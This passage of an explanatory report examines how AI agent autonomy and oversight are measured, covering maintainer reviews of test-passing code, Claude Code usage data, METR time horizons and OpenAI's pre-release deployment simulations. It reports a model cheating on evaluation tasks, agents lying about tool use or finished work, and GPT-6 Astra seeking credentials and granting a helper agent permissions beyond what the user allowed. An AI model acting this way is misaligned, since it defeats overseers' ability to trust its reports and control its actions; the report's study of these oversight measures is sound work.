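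Neither interval accounts for selection bias. Pan and colleagues found the interviewed teams through professional contacts and industry events, and most were in the Americas. They advertised the survey on social networks and at conferences and courses about agents. Companies that had tried an agent and abandoned it had little chance of being included. The results are good evidence of how some working deployments operate, but they can't establish that short runs and fixed workflows made those deployments succeed.

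The practices may also have changed. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which are several generations old. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 products has a slightly later cut-off, 31 December 2025, but it records public documentation rather than what companies do. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the products, and documented isolation from other systems for nine. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Some products may have controls that their developers haven't described, so a customer would have to ask the developer or test the product to find out.

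In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommended that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, many of the systems in the 2025 survey already had too much access to sensitive data, even if they ran for only a few steps.

### When a passing result is still unusable

If people check an agent's work before it reaches the live system, the agent's usefulness depends on how much of that work they accept. Automatic tests can be a poor guide to this. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference between test results and acceptance for software. It used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Automatic tests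 decide whether the agent's fix has succeeded.

METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes those projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would accept each one. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

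The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, although all of these had been accepted before. To adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

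The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason:

- The change did not properly solve the problem, or it contained bugs.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was too long, badly written or inconsistent with the project's standards.

Only the last kind could be a matter of taste, but an untidy change still makes more work for later maintainers. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores, so reviewers' minor objections don't explain the whole difference.

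Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR had the maintainers review 31 of the AI changes that had failed. The maintainers would have accepted a failed change on only one of 27 tasks. In these three projects, undeserved passes were a much bigger problem than undeserved failures.

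The difference may not be the same size for current agents. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the second half of 2025. Each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work. METR thinks better instructions probably could solve many of the remaining problems. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark itself "Flawed".

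The reasons for rejection are more likely to carry over than the rejection rate. A test covers one task, but on a live platform other software depends on the result and people have to work with it afterwards. The refund agent might pay the right customer the right amount and pass its test, yet record the refund under the wrong tax code, which an accountant then has to correct by hand.

The shop could look for such problems by copying METR's design. A clerk would review a mix of refunds handled by the agent in the testbed and by experienced staff, without knowing which were which. If the clerk accepted 95% of the staff's refunds but only 70% of the agent's refunds that had passed the test, the shop would have a reason to delay connecting the agent to the live system. The clerk's comments would also help the shop decide whether to fix the agent, the test or the way the agent enters refunds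 in the accounts.

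## How much autonomy do agents exercise in production?

Pan and colleagues' survey covers the limits that teams say they place on their agents. Usage records can show how independently agents work within such limits. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of its own usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. Its measures reflect the autonomy agents exercise more directly than survey answers do, but most of them also change for reasons that have little to do with autonomy.

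### Whole sessions and single tool calls

The study uses data from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow a session from start to finish and see when the agent starts work or asks a question, and when a user interrupts it. The second is the public API, through which thousands of other companies connect their software to Claude models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic.

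Claude Code data gives a more detailed view of agents' work, but it comes from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API covers a wider range of uses, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session. If the online shop's refund agent ran on a Claude model, the sample might include one of its calls to the refund tool, with the instructions and the conversation up to that point. It wouldn't show whether a clerk reversed the refund the next day.

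Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that needs 200 calls to fix a bug counts 50 times as much as a refund agent that settles a request in four. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, but its share of all agents could be much smaller.

The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so a Claude model classified them. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

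### How long the agent works before it stops

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

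Turn duration reflects exercised autonomy, because the agent works without human input during a turn, but it also reflects speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in fast mode, even though the user gave the agent just as much freedom. Splitting a job among parallel subagents also shortens turns, while a slow computer lengthens them.

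New users can also change the figure. Suppose 1,000 out of a million turns last longer than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. If newcomers add a million short turns, the top 0.1% contains 2,000 turns and the percentile drops, even though nobody has changed how they use the agent. Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays may also have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

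The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The inference is reasonable, although a jump would also be hard to see if users took weeks to give a new model their hardest work.

Other companies can measure turns in their own records. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as the series of interactions between two human inputs. It combines turn durations with productivity data from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. Combining the two could help distinguish an agent that gets a lot done alone from one that is just slow.

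### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. This rate measures permitted autonomy, which is what the user allows regardless of what the agent then does.

Some of the increase probably comes from the default setting. Newcomers who approve each action manually may not have discovered auto-approval yet. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, describes the level of autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. If Anthropic made auto-approval the default, the rate would jump even if users' trust stayed the same.

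The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the agent after ten sessions don't appear at that end of the curve, and they might never have come to trust it even if they had continued.

Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users, who also used auto-approval more. Anthropic attributes this pattern to a change in how people supervise. Users who approve each action can correct the agent at that point and seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong.

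The explanation is plausible, but the rate per turn depends on how long turns are. If newcomers' turns averaged 45 seconds and experienced users' turns 90 seconds (invented figures), newcomers' 5% interruption rate would mean one interruption per 15 minutes of work, and experienced users' 9% rate would mean one per about 17 minutes. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often for the same amount of work. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

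A turn without an interruption is also ambiguous, because the user may have watched closely and been satisfied, or may not have been watching. Some users check the work only at the end, which the review of agent software lists as one of three common forms of oversight, alongside approval before each consequential action and automatic requests for help when the software detects a risk. A programmer who reads every changed line before keeping it may supervise a fully auto-approved session more carefully than someone who approves forty actions one by one.

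### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code can also limit its own exercised autonomy by asking a question. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, the agent's own stops increased faster than users' interruptions. Claude then grouped the reasons for each kind of stop, and the most common were as follows:

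| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
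| To get approval for an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Interpreting the totals requires knowing why agents stopped and why users interrupted them. An agent that stops to offer a choice of approaches leaves the user a decision it could have made itself. An agent that stops because it lacks the right password has reached the limits of its permissions and may have no other option. A user who interrupts because the agent is stuck, or because they already have enough help, isn't necessarily correcting a bad decision.

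Anthropic trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks and regards Claude's questions as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that a planning mode in the product may affect how often it asks. Checking whether Claude asks when it should would require examining the turns in which it carried on without asking, which a count of questions leaves out.

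### What can be inferred from one tool call?

For the API sample, Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
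| Hiding code that steals access keys in an ordinary software feature | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Checking whether a computer system is healthy | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Risk and autonomy vary separately in the table. The individual scores are much less certain, because Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number. Anthropic recommends using the scores only to compare actions. Even some comparisons are surprising. Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading scored lower for risk than installing bug fixes, perhaps because Claude treated many of the trades as simulated.

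About 80% of tool calls in the sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, although that is still about 8,000 calls.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude, the classifier, sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right. If *f* is the share of "human involved" labels that are wrong, the 73% estimate falls to 73% × (1 − *f*), or about 66% if *f* is 10%.

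A classifier could easily mislabel an unattended refund as having a human in the loop. The refund agent's transcript contains messages from a human, but that human is the customer, who isn't supervising the agent.

The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the tool calls. Involvement in the whole workflow could be higher, because companies may have staff who review an agent's work later, outside the records that Anthropic receives. For example, if an accountant releases all refunds each evening, the classifier cannot detect that oversight.

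Human involvement also appeared less common in harder work, at 67% of the sample's calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. This may be partly because approving hundreds of steps is impractical. Experienced users may also submit more of the complex tasks, but Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't know how experienced the API's users are.

How much of this traffic comes from production is also uncertain. The refund agent's tool calls look the same in the testbed and in the live shop, and Anthropic cannot see whether any money moves. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations, and it could not determine whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. The 0.8% may therefore include actions that only looked irreversible because a testbed was realistic. The sample is good evidence of what people build and test with Claude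 models, but weaker evidence of what agents do in production.

### METR's time horizon

Anthropic concludes from its data that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One of its comparisons uses METR's time horizon, a measure of capability. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

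The first step is to time people on the tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The mean excludes people who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, so a hard task may appear shorter than it would be for a typical professional. The models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

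METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the probability is 50%. With a horizon of five hours and β = 1, for example, the agent would succeed on 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks.

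The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but cautions against taking that figure literally because the test has few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guessed than measured.

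The shortage of long tasks has since become the main problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an updated set of tasks but reports that the latest models could already do most of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

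In June 2026, METR could not produce a reliable value for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives three results:

| How METR scored the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so for this model the scoring rule matters more than a difference of several years in human task times would. An operator might reasonably prefer the lowest figure, because a refund agent that games its instructions hasn't done its job.

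### Could agents handle more autonomy than they are given?

Anthropic compares the nearly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. The five hours are the time a human would need, while the 42 minutes are the time the agent took, so the difference between them doesn't show that users leave more than four hours of autonomy unused. An agent might finish five hours of human work in a 20-minute turn. At that rate, a 42-minute turn could contain more than a full working day of human work.

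The success rates differ as well. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, which few users would accept from an agent they leave alone with their code. METR's tasks also involve no human interaction and have no real consequences, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks something or the user interrupts. A 45-second turn may also be short just because the user asked for something small. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but takes them together as a sign that the autonomy people grant lags behind capability.

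Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code provides a better comparison. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention evidently didn't prevent better results. But Anthropic released better models during those months, and employees may have reduced their involvement only as fast as the models improved. In that case, they would never have given Claude less autonomy than it could handle. The doubling also depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks were challenging and which sessions succeeded.

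In real software projects, by contrast, maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. An earlier METR study (2025) of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects also found that agents often wrote working code that could not be used without changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) argues more broadly that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much AI companies have automated their own research, and proposes separate measures of automation and oversight.

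The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make a similar argument, that models can already do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell agents, so they also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. An overhang probably exists for some users, such as those who approve every step of work that they never correct. The published data don't establish how large it is or which tasks it covers. A company could measure it by randomly assigning similar tasks to step-by-step approval or auto-approval and comparing the amount of usable work and the number of errors.

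### Success at real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave estimates for tasks in the company's own research. Like METR's horizon, it measures a task's length by the time a human would need, but its tasks come from actual work.

| Human time needed | Agents' success alone, March 2026 | Agents' success alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

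The October figures suggest that agents working alone at OpenAI reach 50% success on tasks of about two or three hours. Four months earlier, even the strictest scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough, because the task lengths and success rates at OpenAI are estimates and the kinds of task differ. It still suggests that a long time horizon on a benchmark is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in a particular workplace.

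Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. If researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, the average would rise even if the agents had not improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, so agents often require close supervision.

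These success rates are closer to a measure of capability than of exercised autonomy, because they don't show how often researchers left the agents alone. Spending doesn't show this either. The median OpenAI researcher's daily usage rose from about $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, at list prices, but the increase could reflect longer independent runs or more runs under close supervision.

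### The 88% of code changes that still need people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides a more direct measure of exercised autonomy, reporting that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. The report concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

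The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that engineers handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The remaining 88% includes both changes that a human nearly rewrote and changes that needed a single remark. Someone reviewed every change before release, including those that agents produced alone.

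Over the same period, AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The two figures are compatible because engineers can direct the work even when AI writes the code. For example, an engineer might choose the design, reject the agent's first draft and request two corrections, while AI writes every line of the final change. That change would count fully towards the share of AI-written code but not towards the share that engineers handed over.

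Statistics on how much code AI writes are much more common. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 25% of new code across Google in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems by May 2026. These figures don't measure how much guidance the AI needed.

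The pace of AI research doesn't show how autonomous the agents are, because research can speed up a great deal while people still direct every project. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi) summarises METR's late-2026 investigation of Anthropic's research, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). It also found that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's chief also credits recent gains to models that help build their successors, and intends to keep humans overseeing the process.

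Human work can also move to a later stage. TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code, mais les humains ralentissent* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which developers using AI produced about 30% more code, but the average review took 10.48 days instead of 7.03. The study found no statistically significant increase in finished software. Turn durations and interruption rates would not include this extra human work because it happens after the agent has stopped.

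### Which measures show autonomy?

The measures differ both in the kind of autonomy they capture and in what else can change them:

| Measure | What it mainly shows | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Exercised autonomy between two human inputs | Model speed, parallel work, new users |
| Full auto-approval | Permitted autonomy | Product defaults, which users stay |
| Interruptions per turn | Active supervision | Length of turns, difficulty of tasks |
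| The agent's own questions | Exercised autonomy that the agent limits itself | Missing passwords, planning mode |
| Human involvement in API calls | Visible human involvement | Classification errors, test traffic |
| Changes handed over entirely | Exercised autonomy up to the final review | Which tasks people choose to hand over |
| Time horizon | Capability | Scoring of cheating, lack of long tasks |
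| Share of code written by AI | Authorship | How much code the AI writes per task |
| Rate of research progress | Speed | Computing power, number of researchers |

The share of changes handed over entirely to agents is the best single measure here of the autonomy they exercise, because it covers a whole piece of work and doesn't depend on how fast the model runs. It needs to be combined with the amount of human work on the other changes and the number of corrections after release. Without the number of corrections, a careless company would appear to have more capable agents than a careful one.

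The shop that uses the refund agent could collect all of this from its own records. For each type of request, it would count the refunds the agent settled without a clerk, the minutes clerks spent on the rest, and the refunds someone later had to correct. It should also record every change of model, approval limit and default setting. If the share of refunds settled without a clerk rose from 60% to 80% in the week the shop raised the approval limit from $20 to $100, the new limit would be the most likely explanation, and the shop would have no reason to conclude that the agent had improved.

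## Can production records predict how a new agent will behave?

The shop's records describe the agent it already has. When a developer releases a new model, the shop must decide whether to switch before it has any records of that model. It can prepare by replaying recorded situations with the new model. OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and published the results in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

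### How a deployment simulation works

1. The researchers randomly sample messages that users sent in recent conversations with the current model.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any they find to the list.
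5. A grader, which is a language model with fixed written instructions, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. The researchers freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Let r(X→Y) be the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that began with model Y, and let r(X) be its rate after release. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2), because GPT-5.2 was the model it replaced. The researchers measure the distance between two rates with an error factor,

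max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁).

A perfect forecast has an error factor of 1. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 in 100,000 and 20 in 100,000 both have an error factor of 2.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven concerned content OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations with attachments and all traffic from business customers, the API and the coding agent Codex, so the main results are about chat.

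### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler predictors. The first was OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the prohibited-content categories. The second was the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

The study's headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. These figures pool three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and include only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers analysed the first two releases in hindsight. Their category-level results also give the figures for other subsets:

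| Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Nine categories, three releases, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Nine categories, three releases, all changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Nine categories, GPT-5.4 only, changes of at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nine categories, GPT-5.4 only, all changes | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| All tracked categories, three releases, changes of at least 1.5 times | 84% | Not available |

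In the first row, three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were in the extremism category. No model gave a prohibited answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation still leads, but by only two cases, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts.

The forecast rates were usually close to the observed ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecast that only ranked them correctly would also produce a high correlation.

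The previous-rate baseline was harder to beat. Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. They scored each forecast *p* with the loss

*L* = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *K* is the number of replies with the misbehaviour among *N* real replies. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was higher, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Five categories show how mixed the results were:

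| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed | GPT-5.2's rate | Error factor of the forecast | Error factor of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

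The simulation had a smaller error factor than the previous-rate baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Evaluators can't use this pattern to choose between the two predictors before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. The simulation can still warn them of a large increase, such as the tripling of lies about tools, whereas the baseline always predicts no change.

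The harassment forecast can be improved by correcting for the simulation's bias. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, they got a rate of 37.6 instead of the true 56.0, so the simulation underestimated harassment for the old model too. Multiplying the old model's true rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 ≈ 54, which reduces the error factor from 1.7 to 1.2. OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a safety report that compares one simulated rate with another so that errors common to both cancel out.

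The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes the next day. The published forecasts were therefore made before the researchers saw the outcomes, but not strictly before the release. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline. The final version beat the hard-prompts baseline (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmation.

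### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from production or because users' conversations have changed since the records were made. Once the new model is in use, researchers can separate the two causes by replaying it on its own conversations. For GPT-5.4,

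r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)].

The first bracket compares real and replayed behaviour on conversations from the same model, so it measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. The second keeps the environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations. The two effects can cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast matches the real rate even though both parts are wrong.

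If the environment had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any GPT-5.4 category would have been about 2.5. The calculator-hacking error was 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5 ≈ 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed.

By July, the median error factor for replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations was 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the rates observed after release. The method is attractive mainly because anyone with the records can check a forecast later, but that check requires developers to keep the forecasting software and the grader stable until then.

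Changes in the conversations were a smaller problem in this test but could matter more elsewhere. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that recent conversations probably allow better forecasts than a sample from a longer period. The refund agent's work is also seasonal, so a replay of requests from October might not predict well how it will handle the returns that follow Christmas.

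### Replaying an agent that uses tools

Researchers can replay a chat from its text alone, but tools make an agent's work harder to replay. If the shop replayed last month's refund requests with the live tools connected, the new agent would pay customers a second time. If it disconnected the tools, the agent wouldn't have the order records it needs. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools.

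Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. GPT-5.5 continued work that had begun with GPT-5.4. The model that imitated the tools had four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that a repeated tool call could return the original result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where the imitator could run commands
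- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers gave another model, the discriminator, the beginning of a trajectory and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The discriminator picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the imitator had no aids and in 49.5% when the imitator had all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

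A result near 50% shows that this discriminator could not tell the endings apart, but another might. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves as it would with real tools. An imitated payment service that always confirms refunds promptly would look realistic in any single trajectory, even if the real service times out once in 200 calls. Comparing misbehaviour rates is a better check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the rates were "just about, within error bars" of those in the real trajectories.

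OpenAI has used the method before three releases. The serious flags in the table mark actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Model | Simulated ending picked as real | Serious flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 47.5% | 0.01%, the same as GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 42% | More than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 42.6% | 0.063%, compared with 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

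The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the last from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The rates are not comparable between rows because OpenAI changed its categories and severity levels. The discriminator changed as well, so the lower percentages in the later rows don't show that the imitation got worse.

The July forecast is the only one of the three that OpenAI reports checking against real use. When employees started working with GPT-5.6 Sol, serious misbehaviour increased about as much as it had in the simulation. OpenAI gives no figures for the real increase, so outsiders cannot calculate an error factor.

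In the September comparison of 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (rough 95% confidence interval 30% to 69%). However, GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often and showed more signs of recognising the test. In one flagged case, a user had asked it to set up an hourly helper agent for failing code checks. It gave the helper more autonomy than the user had permitted by granting it every available permission and turning off approval for individual actions.

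All these rates depend on the grader. OpenAI's grader for coding work recognised 97.6% of known serious cases in repeated tests on 21 transcripts. To simulate an unknown kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each category from the grader's instructions and reran the grader. It rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next lower rating. Forecasts of familiar misbehaviour are therefore more trustworthy than a finding that nothing new has appeared.

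### Rare failures

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million replies. OpenAI considers the method unsuitable for behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages.

A small company reaches this limit much sooner. If the shop replays 3,000 refund requests, a failure that affects one request in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing. Replaying every request ten times would reveal more of the agent's random errors, but it would not add any situations missing from the shop's records.

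Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose large refunds make up 1% of requests and the shop makes them half of its sample. To estimate the overall failure rate, it would multiply the failure rate for large refunds by 0.01 and the rate for all other requests by 0.99, then add the two results. This works only if the shop knows which requests are risky and has enough of them on record.

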